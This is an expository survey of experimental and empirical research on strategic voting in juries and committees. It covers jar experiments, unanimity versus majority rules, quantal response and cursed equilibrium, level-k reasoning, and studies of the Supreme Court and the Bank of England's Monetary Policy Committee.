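Other experiments observe how people vote when they are given signals for free instead of choosing whether to buy them. Under unanimity, many participants vote against their own signal, and in small groups they do so about as often as the theory predicts. Much less of this voting seems to come from reasoning about being pivotal than the theory assumes, though. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model also predicts that larger groups will convict more innocent defendants under unanimity, but in these experiments they have not.

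### Jars in place of defendants

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports the first laboratory test of the theory. Two jars of different colours stood for guilt and innocence. Each participant privately drew one ball, which matched the jar's colour with probability 0.7, and then voted for one of the jars. The experimenters varied the size of the group (three or six), the rule (majority or unanimity) and whether members took a straw poll before voting. Each member earned 50 cents if the group decided correctly and 5 cents if it didn't, so the two kinds of mistake were equally bad and q was 0.5.

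Under majority rule, the equilibrium is for members to follow their signals, and most participants did. Under unanimity, 48 Caltech students each voted in 15 groups. The table's predictions come from the symmetric equilibrium in which members with i signals randomise.

| Unanimity, no straw poll | Threes: predicted | Threes: observed | Sixes: predicted | Sixes: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members with g who vote to convict | 100% | 95% | 100% | 90% |
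| Members with i who vote to convict | 31% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 14% | 19% | 19% | 3% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 50% | 53% | 48% | 73% |

Members with i signals voted to convict far too often for the experimenters to dismiss it as carelessness, and they did so more often in groups of six than in groups of three, as the theory predicts. But wrongful convictions nearly disappeared as the group grew, when the theory says they should have become more common. The 3% figure is rough because it comes from a single wrongful conviction among 34 groups with an innocent defendant, but if the true rate were 19%, the chance of seeing one or none would be below 1%. Guarnaschelli and colleagues also found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the reverse of what the 1998 model implies.

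When participants took a straw poll, most reported their signals truthfully, and the final votes largely followed the poll. This agrees with Coughlan's argument about talking before the vote and with Goeree and Yariv's later experiment.

Seven years later, in *Information Aggregation and Equilibrium Selection in Committees*, Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2007) compared these results with new ones from students at UCLA. Some of the new groups stayed together for 30 decisions, like a board of directors, while the experimenters reshuffled others every round. Some groups voted simultaneously, and others voted in turn, with members seeing the earlier votes. All needed unanimity to convict. The signals were right about two-thirds of the time, slightly less often than at Caltech.

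| Unanimity | Votes to convict on i: threes | Votes to convict on i: sixes | Innocent convicted: threes | Innocent convicted: sixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted (p = 0.67) | 32% | 66% | 16% | 21% |
| At once, new groups (Caltech) | 36% | 48% | 19% | 3% |
| At once, same group | 35% | 52% | 6% | 1% |
| In turn, new groups | 39% | 62% | 21% | 13% |
| In turn, same group | 44% | 50% | 22% | 13% |

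The Caltech voting pattern was almost unchanged in an experiment with different students, software and instructions. Interacting repeatedly didn't lead groups to a better equilibrium. In the best equilibrium available to these groups, two members follow their signals and the rest always convict. A group that votes this way does exactly as well as one member deciding alone, who would be right 70% of the time at Caltech. The Caltech groups of three were right about 64% of the time and the groups of six about 62%, if guilty and innocent defendants count equally. Ali and colleagues did not test whether the differences between treatments were statistically significant, because decisions by the same person are not independent.

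### How small errors protect the innocent

If each member of a unanimous jury, whatever her signal, slips and votes to acquit at least a fraction ε of the time, a jury of n convicts with probability at most (1−ε)^n. With slips of 5%, that is 54% for twelve jurors and 8% for fifty. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's limits, in which a very large unanimous jury still convicts a fixed share of innocent defendants, hold only if members with g signals never slip. With any fixed rate of slips, the probability of conviction falls to zero as the jury grows, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

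Guarnaschelli and colleagues explained their results with quantal response equilibrium, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had introduced in 1995. Members choose the better vote more often than the worse one, but not always, and the more they stand to gain the less they err. In the usual version

Pr(vote yes | signal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ · gain from voting yes)),

where λ measures how precisely people respond to the stakes. At λ = 0 everyone tosses a coin, and as λ grows without limit the votes approach an ordinary equilibrium. Members know that the others err too, so their beliefs about what a pivotal vote implies allow for it.

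A calculation shows how this reverses the prediction. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, signals are still 70% accurate, and λ, the single number that sets the size of people's errors, is 12. Groups of three then have an equilibrium in which 99% of members with g signals and 40% of those with i signals vote to convict. In groups of six, the figures are 93% and 55%. A member of the larger group is pivotal less often, so she gains less from voting well and makes more mistakes. Because conviction needs all six votes, each mistaken vote by a member with a g signal blocks it. The equilibrium rate of wrongful convictions falls from 19% in groups of three to 9% in groups of six, while the share of guilty defendants who go free rises from 47% to 71%.

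The fit is only weak evidence of how people think, however. Quantal response equilibrium still assumes that voters respond to what being pivotal implies, only with noise, and a parameter chosen to match the data will usually bring a model closer to it. In the six-member Caltech groups, half the members with i signals voted to convict, the same share that coin-tossing would produce. But 90% of those with g signals voted to convict, so the members as a whole were not voting at random.

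### Why a vote against one's signal proves little

Esponda and Vespa (2012) noted in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* that bidders in auctions regularly suffer the winner's curse because they fail to infer what winning implies. Yet people in voting experiments seemed to make the same kind of inference without much trouble.

Their explanation is that the voting experiments could not detect the failure. A participant who votes to convict on an i signal may have reasoned that her vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict. But she may instead not want to decide the case alone, since under unanimity a single vote to acquit settles it. She may also hold odd beliefs about how the others vote. Unless a researcher assumes that participants predict each other's strategies correctly, some belief will justify almost any vote. Earlier experimenters had tested strategic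 voting against just one alternative, sincere voting, so they counted every vote against a signal as strategic.

Esponda and Vespa had each participant vote with two computer voters, so she did not have to guess how other people would vote. In each round a computer picked a ball from a jar of ten, some red and some blue. The participant knew how many balls there were of each colour but did not see the ball, and had to vote Red or Blue. The computer voters saw the ball. If it was red, both voted Red. If it was blue, each voted Blue with a probability that the participant knew. She earned $2 if the majority of the three votes matched the ball's colour.

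The participant's vote changes the result only when the computers disagree, which can happen only when the ball is blue. The participant should therefore vote Blue in every round, even if nine of the ten balls are red. Working this out requires no arithmetic or reasoning about what other people think. With seven red balls, and computers that vote Blue half the time when the ball is blue, voting Blue wins 92.5% of the time and voting Red wins 77.5%.

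After 47 rounds without feedback, 79% of participants were still not voting strategically. Among those who learned the ball's colour and everyone's votes after each round, half were not. Asking participants two pointed questions, including how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers disagreed, had no significant effect. A written explanation of the right answer raised the share of strategic voters from 28% to 57% without feedback and from 52% to 62% with it. Many people voted correctly in the round that matched the worked example but not when the colours were switched.

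Esponda and Vespa then let 58 new participants see the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22% failed. Most could work out that a split meant a blue ball when they saw the split. When the experimenters afterwards asked the same people how to vote without seeing the computers' votes, 79% gave the wrong advice, although they had just played 93 rounds in which they saw them. The difficulty seems to lie more in reasoning from an event that may not have happened than in learning from other people's behaviour. When they could see the votes, most participants also voted correctly in the few rounds where their own vote was pivotal, which is evidence against the idea that people ignore the problem because their vote so rarely matters.

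In another variant, the computers' votes gave no information about the ball's color. The participant earned $2 if at least one of the three votes matched that color. The rules prevented both computers from voting Blue, so at least one always voted Red, and the participant could guarantee the $2 by voting Blue. About 65% of participants failed this task too.

The people who failed to vote strategically did not all vote sincerely. Some voted for the more likely colour in the jar, as a sincere voter would, but others voted for the colour the computers were more likely to choose, and many switched between the two. An experiment that tests strategic voting only against sincere voting will therefore misclassify some people as strategic and others as sincere.

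The setting is simpler than a jury, and its artificiality may make people careless. But the participants had answered paid questions about the instructions, most of them correctly, and those who voted strategically made almost no mistakes once they had started, so people seem either to understand the reason to vote strategically or not.

### What voters write to a partner

In *Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2023) studied the reasoning behind votes by having two people play together as a single juror and explain their proposed votes to each other in writing. Research assistants then sorted the messages by depth of reasoning, using the level-k scheme. A level-0 voter ignores her signal. A level-1 voter assumes that the others are at level 0, so she learns nothing from being pivotal and follows her signal. A level-2 voter assumes that the others follow their signals,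 so under unanimity she votes to convict whatever her own signal is. A level-3 voter assumes that the others always convict, so she follows her signal.

The red jar needed a unanimous vote. One participant explained voting for it by writing, "I'd take red, because if anyone else takes blue it'll be blue anyway", while another wrote that turtles like red.

*Strategic Reasoning in Jury Decisions*, by Çelebi and Penczynski, presents results for 96 participants in Mannheim. Of the classified messages, 21% were at level 0, 49% at level 1, 29% at level 2 and 2% at level 3. Participants voted as their level implied. In groups of three and of six, those at level 1 voted to convict despite a contrary signal less than 10% of the time, and those at level 2 did so more than 90% of the time.

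When signals are independent and two-thirds accurate, the equilibrium rate of these contrary votes doubles from 32% with three members to 66% with six. Among participants, the rate rose only from 32% to 36%. Participants whose messages showed level 2 reasoning cast three-quarters of the contrary votes in groups of three, but only half in groups of six. The problem is harder with six members, and more participants gave up on reasoning about it, with the share at level 0 rising from 14% to 28%. Wrongful convictions fell from 16% to 2%, whereas the theory predicted a rise from 16% to 21%.

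So the close match in groups of three, at Caltech and in Mannheim, is partly luck. In Mannheim almost nobody mixed votes in the equilibrium proportion. About a third of participants reasoned one step ahead and always voted to convict, half followed their signals, and the average was close to the prediction. The theory can still be defended for groups of three on the grounds that only the average matters, since a group that needs a unanimous vote can do as well when its members play different roles as when they randomise. That defence fails for groups of six, where the average was wrong too.

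Sorting messages is a matter of judgement, and 215 of the 744 decisions came with no message. Still, the share who reasoned strategically in Mannheim, a little under a third, falls between the 21% and 50% that Esponda and Vespa found by a quite different method. The Mannheim study is also the first chapter of the dissertation *Essays in experimental economics* (Çelebi, 2024), which offers level-k as an alternative to equilibrium accounts of strategic voting.

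### Voters who underrate what others know

Eyster and Rabin's *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005) describes part of this failure, which Esponda and Vespa later measured. In a cursed equilibrium, each player correctly predicts how often the others take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. A parameter χ measures this mistake on a scale from 0, where players are fully rational, to 1, where they treat other people's actions as unrelated to what those people know.

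In their example, a used car priced at $1,000 is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller knows which it is and will sell only if it is worthless. A buyer with χ above two-thirds underestimates how much the seller's decision depends on the car's value, and so buys a worthless car.

For a juror, the definition reduces to a simple rule. Her belief in guilt, given that she is pivotal, is

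(1−χ) × the correct belief + χ × the belief her own signal gives her.

In the three-juror example, Ann has an i signal, her colleagues follow their signals, and the rule is unanimity. The correct belief is 0.8 and her signal alone gives 0.2, so her cursed belief is 0.8 − 0.6χ. Her threshold of doubt is 0.7, so she votes against her signal only if χ is below one-sixth. Even a slight tendency to underrate the others' information is therefore enough to make her vote with her signal.

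In the recurring example, cursedness has a different effect, because a g signal alone gives a belief of only 0.8 and jurors need 0.9. Being pivotal cannot raise a cursed juror's belief above (1−χ) + 0.8χ, so jurors with χ above one-half never vote to convict, whatever the threshold. A jury made up of such jurors would acquit everyone, even under the 7-of-12 rule, which makes the best use of their signals.

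When voters are cursed, large electorates can also decide less reliably than theorists had concluded. Fully cursed members vote on their own signals alone whatever the threshold, so a large committee with 70% accurate signals that needs 76% of the votes to convict would acquit almost everyone. Eyster and Rabin conclude that a rule works well for such voters only if it would work well when everyone votes naively.

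Eyster and Rabin found no direct support for cursedness in the Caltech jury groups of three, and some in the groups of six. In their formula, cursedness makes members with i signals less willing to convict. In groups of six, these members voted to convict 48% of the time instead of the predicted 65%, and a χ of about 0.4 would account for that if members with g signals never made mistakes. In groups of three, the same χ would bring the rate down to 8%, but participants voted to convict 36% of the time. Eyster and Rabin add that, after allowing for how costly each error was, participants made cursed errors more often than other errors.

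Cursed equilibrium, as Eyster and Rabin defined it, does not explain why people learn from a vote they have seen but not from one they have to imagine. In Cohen and Li's *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), players neglect information from hypothetical events but draw inferences from events they observe, which is the pattern in Esponda and Vespa's data.

### Twelve jurors, one after another

If people learn better from votes they can see, letting a jury vote in turn should bring it closer to the equilibrium, although Dekel and Piccione's result implies that, in theory, voting in turn should make no difference.

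Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, tested juries of twelve, some needing all twelve votes to convict and others ten. Signals were right 75% of the time. Each juror received $4 for a correct verdict, $2 for acquitting a guilty defendant and nothing for convicting an innocent one, which puts the threshold of doubt at two-thirds.

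| | Predicted | Voting at once | Voting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Twelve votes needed** | | | |
| Jurors with g who convict | 100% | 78% | 97% |
| Jurors with i who convict | 72% | 19% | 56% |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 6% | 0 of 39 | 4 of 48 |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 58% | 21 of 21 | 35 of 52 |
| **Ten votes needed** | | | |
| Jurors with g who convict | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Jurors with i who convict | 39% | 15% | 35% |
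| Innocent defendants convicted | 4% | 0 of 28 | 7 of 46 |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 27% | 30 of 32 | 18 of 54 |

(The paper gives 73% as the predicted rate of acquitting the guilty when ten votes are needed. The predicted voting rates imply that 73% is the rate of convicting them.)

Juries that voted simultaneously convicted almost nobody. Jurors with i signals mostly voted to acquit, but so did a fifth of the jurors with g signals, which neither sincere nor strategic voting can explain. With twelve jurors, mistakes this frequent make the (1−ε)^n problem severe. Jurors had little reason to be careful, because if the others vote at the rates in the table, a juror under unanimity decides the verdict in about one guilty case in 150.

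Votes were much closer to the equilibrium when jurors voted in turn, and the difference was statistically significant under both rules. Under unanimity, jurors whose own i signal was outweighed by the votes already cast went along with those votes 87 times and followed their signal 18 times. This 83% success rate is close to the 78% rate among Esponda and Vespa's participants who saw the computers' votes first.

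Another possible explanation is that jurors copy earlier votes. In one round, the first four jurors all held i signals, which were evidence of innocence, but voted to convict. The other eight, four of whom also held i signals, voted the same way, and the jury unanimously convicted an innocent defendant. The first few votes could fit the equilibrium, in which 72% of jurors with i signals vote to convict, and the later jurors may have been right to treat those votes as weak evidence of guilt. But the same sequence would also occur if each later juror copied the previous one. Ali and colleagues suspected copying in their groups of six, where voting in turn produced more convictions of both innocent and guilty defendants.

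### The chance to tip a group

The theory assumes that members care only about the verdict. Davenport and Winet (2022) argue in *Pivotal voting* that people also dislike being the reason a group fails to reach one.

Davenport and Winet's field evidence comes from 1,960 criminal trials in Louisiana between 2011 and 2016, when ten votes out of twelve were enough to convict or acquit and any other split hung the jury. Fewer than 1% of the juries ended with nine votes to convict, while 17% ended with ten. Davenport and Winet take this jump as a sign that jurors tend to complete a verdict when they can.

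A cluster of verdicts at ten to two is weak evidence that jurors vote to finish deliberating. Jurors split nine to three have reason to keep talking until they reach ten to two, when they can stop. Verdicts will therefore cluster there even if no juror cares about finishing. Davenport and Winet themselves warned that the strength of the evidence or the make-up of the juries could explain the pattern, and they turned to experiments.

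In one of these, 261 participants judged a player who had kept 80 cents of a dollar and given away 20. Each learned that three other judges had voted two to one for punishment. If the group needed three votes to punish, the participant could cast the deciding vote. If it needed four, the group would fall short however she voted, and the case would pass to another group. Participants in both conditions had the same information about what the player deserved, but 60% of those who could cast the deciding vote chose to punish, compared with 40% of those who could not.

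A strategic voter with nothing at stake may vote either way, so the theory doesn't count the 40% as a mistake. But the gap can't come from what voters usually infer from being pivotal, because that inference depends on other people's information, which was identical. In a larger experiment with groups of twelve and thresholds of ten, eleven and twelve, the figures were 60% and 47%. Participants who could tip the group also rated the player as more deserving of punishment, 4.2 on average against 3.7, although those asked before they saw the other votes had given equal ratings.

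The effect did not extend to acquittal. With a two-to-one vote against punishment, 74% of participants voted to let the player off when their vote could decide the outcome, and 73% did when it could not. In another study, people who read about a juror blocking a conviction held that juror more responsible for the outcome than one who went along. The difference was small when seven votes were enough and much larger when all twelve were needed.

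Davenport and Winet's *Supplementary Information for Pivotal voting* reports other results from the same project, which suggest the motive is general rather than punitive. In a trivia game with money at stake, players were more likely to choose an answer when their vote could make it the group's official answer, and this effect was stronger if they thought they were playing with people they had just chatted to. Hiding the other judges' votes reduced punishment by 12 percentage points, but this was not quite statistically significant, and the study was too small to show whether hiding votes weakens the effect of being able to tip the group.

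In the experiments with jars, a reluctance to be the one who blocks a conviction would make members with i signals vote to convict under unanimity, even if they inferred nothing about guilt. It also complicates Coughlan's defence of unanimity, which fails if a mistrial is much worse when the defendant is guilty than when he is innocent. If members have no similar dislike of blocking acquittals, their reluctance makes a mistrial worse for them when the defendant is guilty but not when he is innocent.

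In Davenport and Winet's data, non-unanimous juries convicted 735 Louisiana defendants. The US Supreme Court, which outlawed such verdicts in 2020, heard the argument that these defendants would have had hung juries under a unanimity rule. Davenport and Winet conclude that if jurors move towards whatever threshold the law sets, some of those juries would have convicted unanimously. The psychologists and the game theorists agree on this, for different reasons.

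### Courts and central banks

In real committees, researchers cannot see members' private signals, and usually nobody learns whether the decision was right. Economists therefore infer both from the pattern of votes. They assume that members' votes are independent once the unknown state and the public facts of the case are fixed, so any agreement beyond what the public facts explain must come from the state. With enough members and cases, they can work out how often each member votes yes in each state. They then use a model of evidence to estimate the quality of each member's private information and her cutoff.

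Matias Iaryczower and Matthew Shum applied this method to the US Supreme Court in *The Value of Information in the Court* (2012). They estimated an equilibrium model in which the justices differ in ideology and hold private information about each case. In their estimates, case-specific information leads justices to vote differently from their initial leaning 44% of the time, so they are far from simply voting their ideology. The court did, however, become more politicised over the last quarter-century of the data.

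*Can Words Get in the Way?* (2018), by Matias Iaryczower, Xiaoxia Shi and Matthew Shum, studies deliberation among judges on the US courts of appeals, using a model in which judges communicate strategically before they vote. Because a game with communication has many equilibria, the data give a range of values, not a single estimate, for the judges' preferences and the quality of their information. For values in that range, deliberation can reduce mistakes if the judges tend to disagree beforehand or if their private information is poor. Otherwise it tends to make the court less effective.

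In *Preferences or Private Assessments on a Monetary Policy Committee?* (2014), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Carlos Velasco Rivera studied the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set interest rates by majority vote. Members' private assessments of the economy strongly influenced their votes, even after allowing for differences in the policies they preferred. Members from inside the Bank had more precise assessments than the outside experts and were more inclined to raise rates. Larger committees made better decisions, but the gains shrank quickly beyond five members.

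Iaryczower, Shum and Shi assume strategic voting and do not test it. Hansen and colleagues estimate their model under both strategic and sincere voting, and one of their results depends on which they assume. The estimated differences in preference between insiders and outsiders are very small if members vote strategically and larger if they vote sincerely.

Votes alone can't show whether committee members vote sincerely or strategically. Suppose a nine-member committee decides by majority, both states are equally likely beforehand, and each member votes yes 80% of the time when yes is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. If private evidence follows a normal distribution in each state, these two rates determine how good a member's evidence is and how strong it must be before she votes yes. If she votes sincerely, this cutoff means that she wants a yes when the chance that it is right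 is above 45%. If she votes strategically, she also considers that the other eight are about three times as likely to split evenly when yes is wrong, and the same cutoff means that she wants a yes when the chance that it is right is above 21%. Both descriptions fit her votes equally well.

If a committee raised its threshold from five votes to seven, a sincere member would vote as before, but a strategic one would start to vote yes on weaker evidence. Researchers cannot observe such a change in the Supreme Court, the appeals panels or the Monetary Policy Committee, which decide by simple majority year after year. They can instead study changes of membership, since a strategic member should adjust her cutoff when a colleague who usually votes no replaces one who usually votes yes, and a sincere member should not. But they have to assume that the new colleague did not change the discussion,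 the choice of cases or anything else that affects votes.
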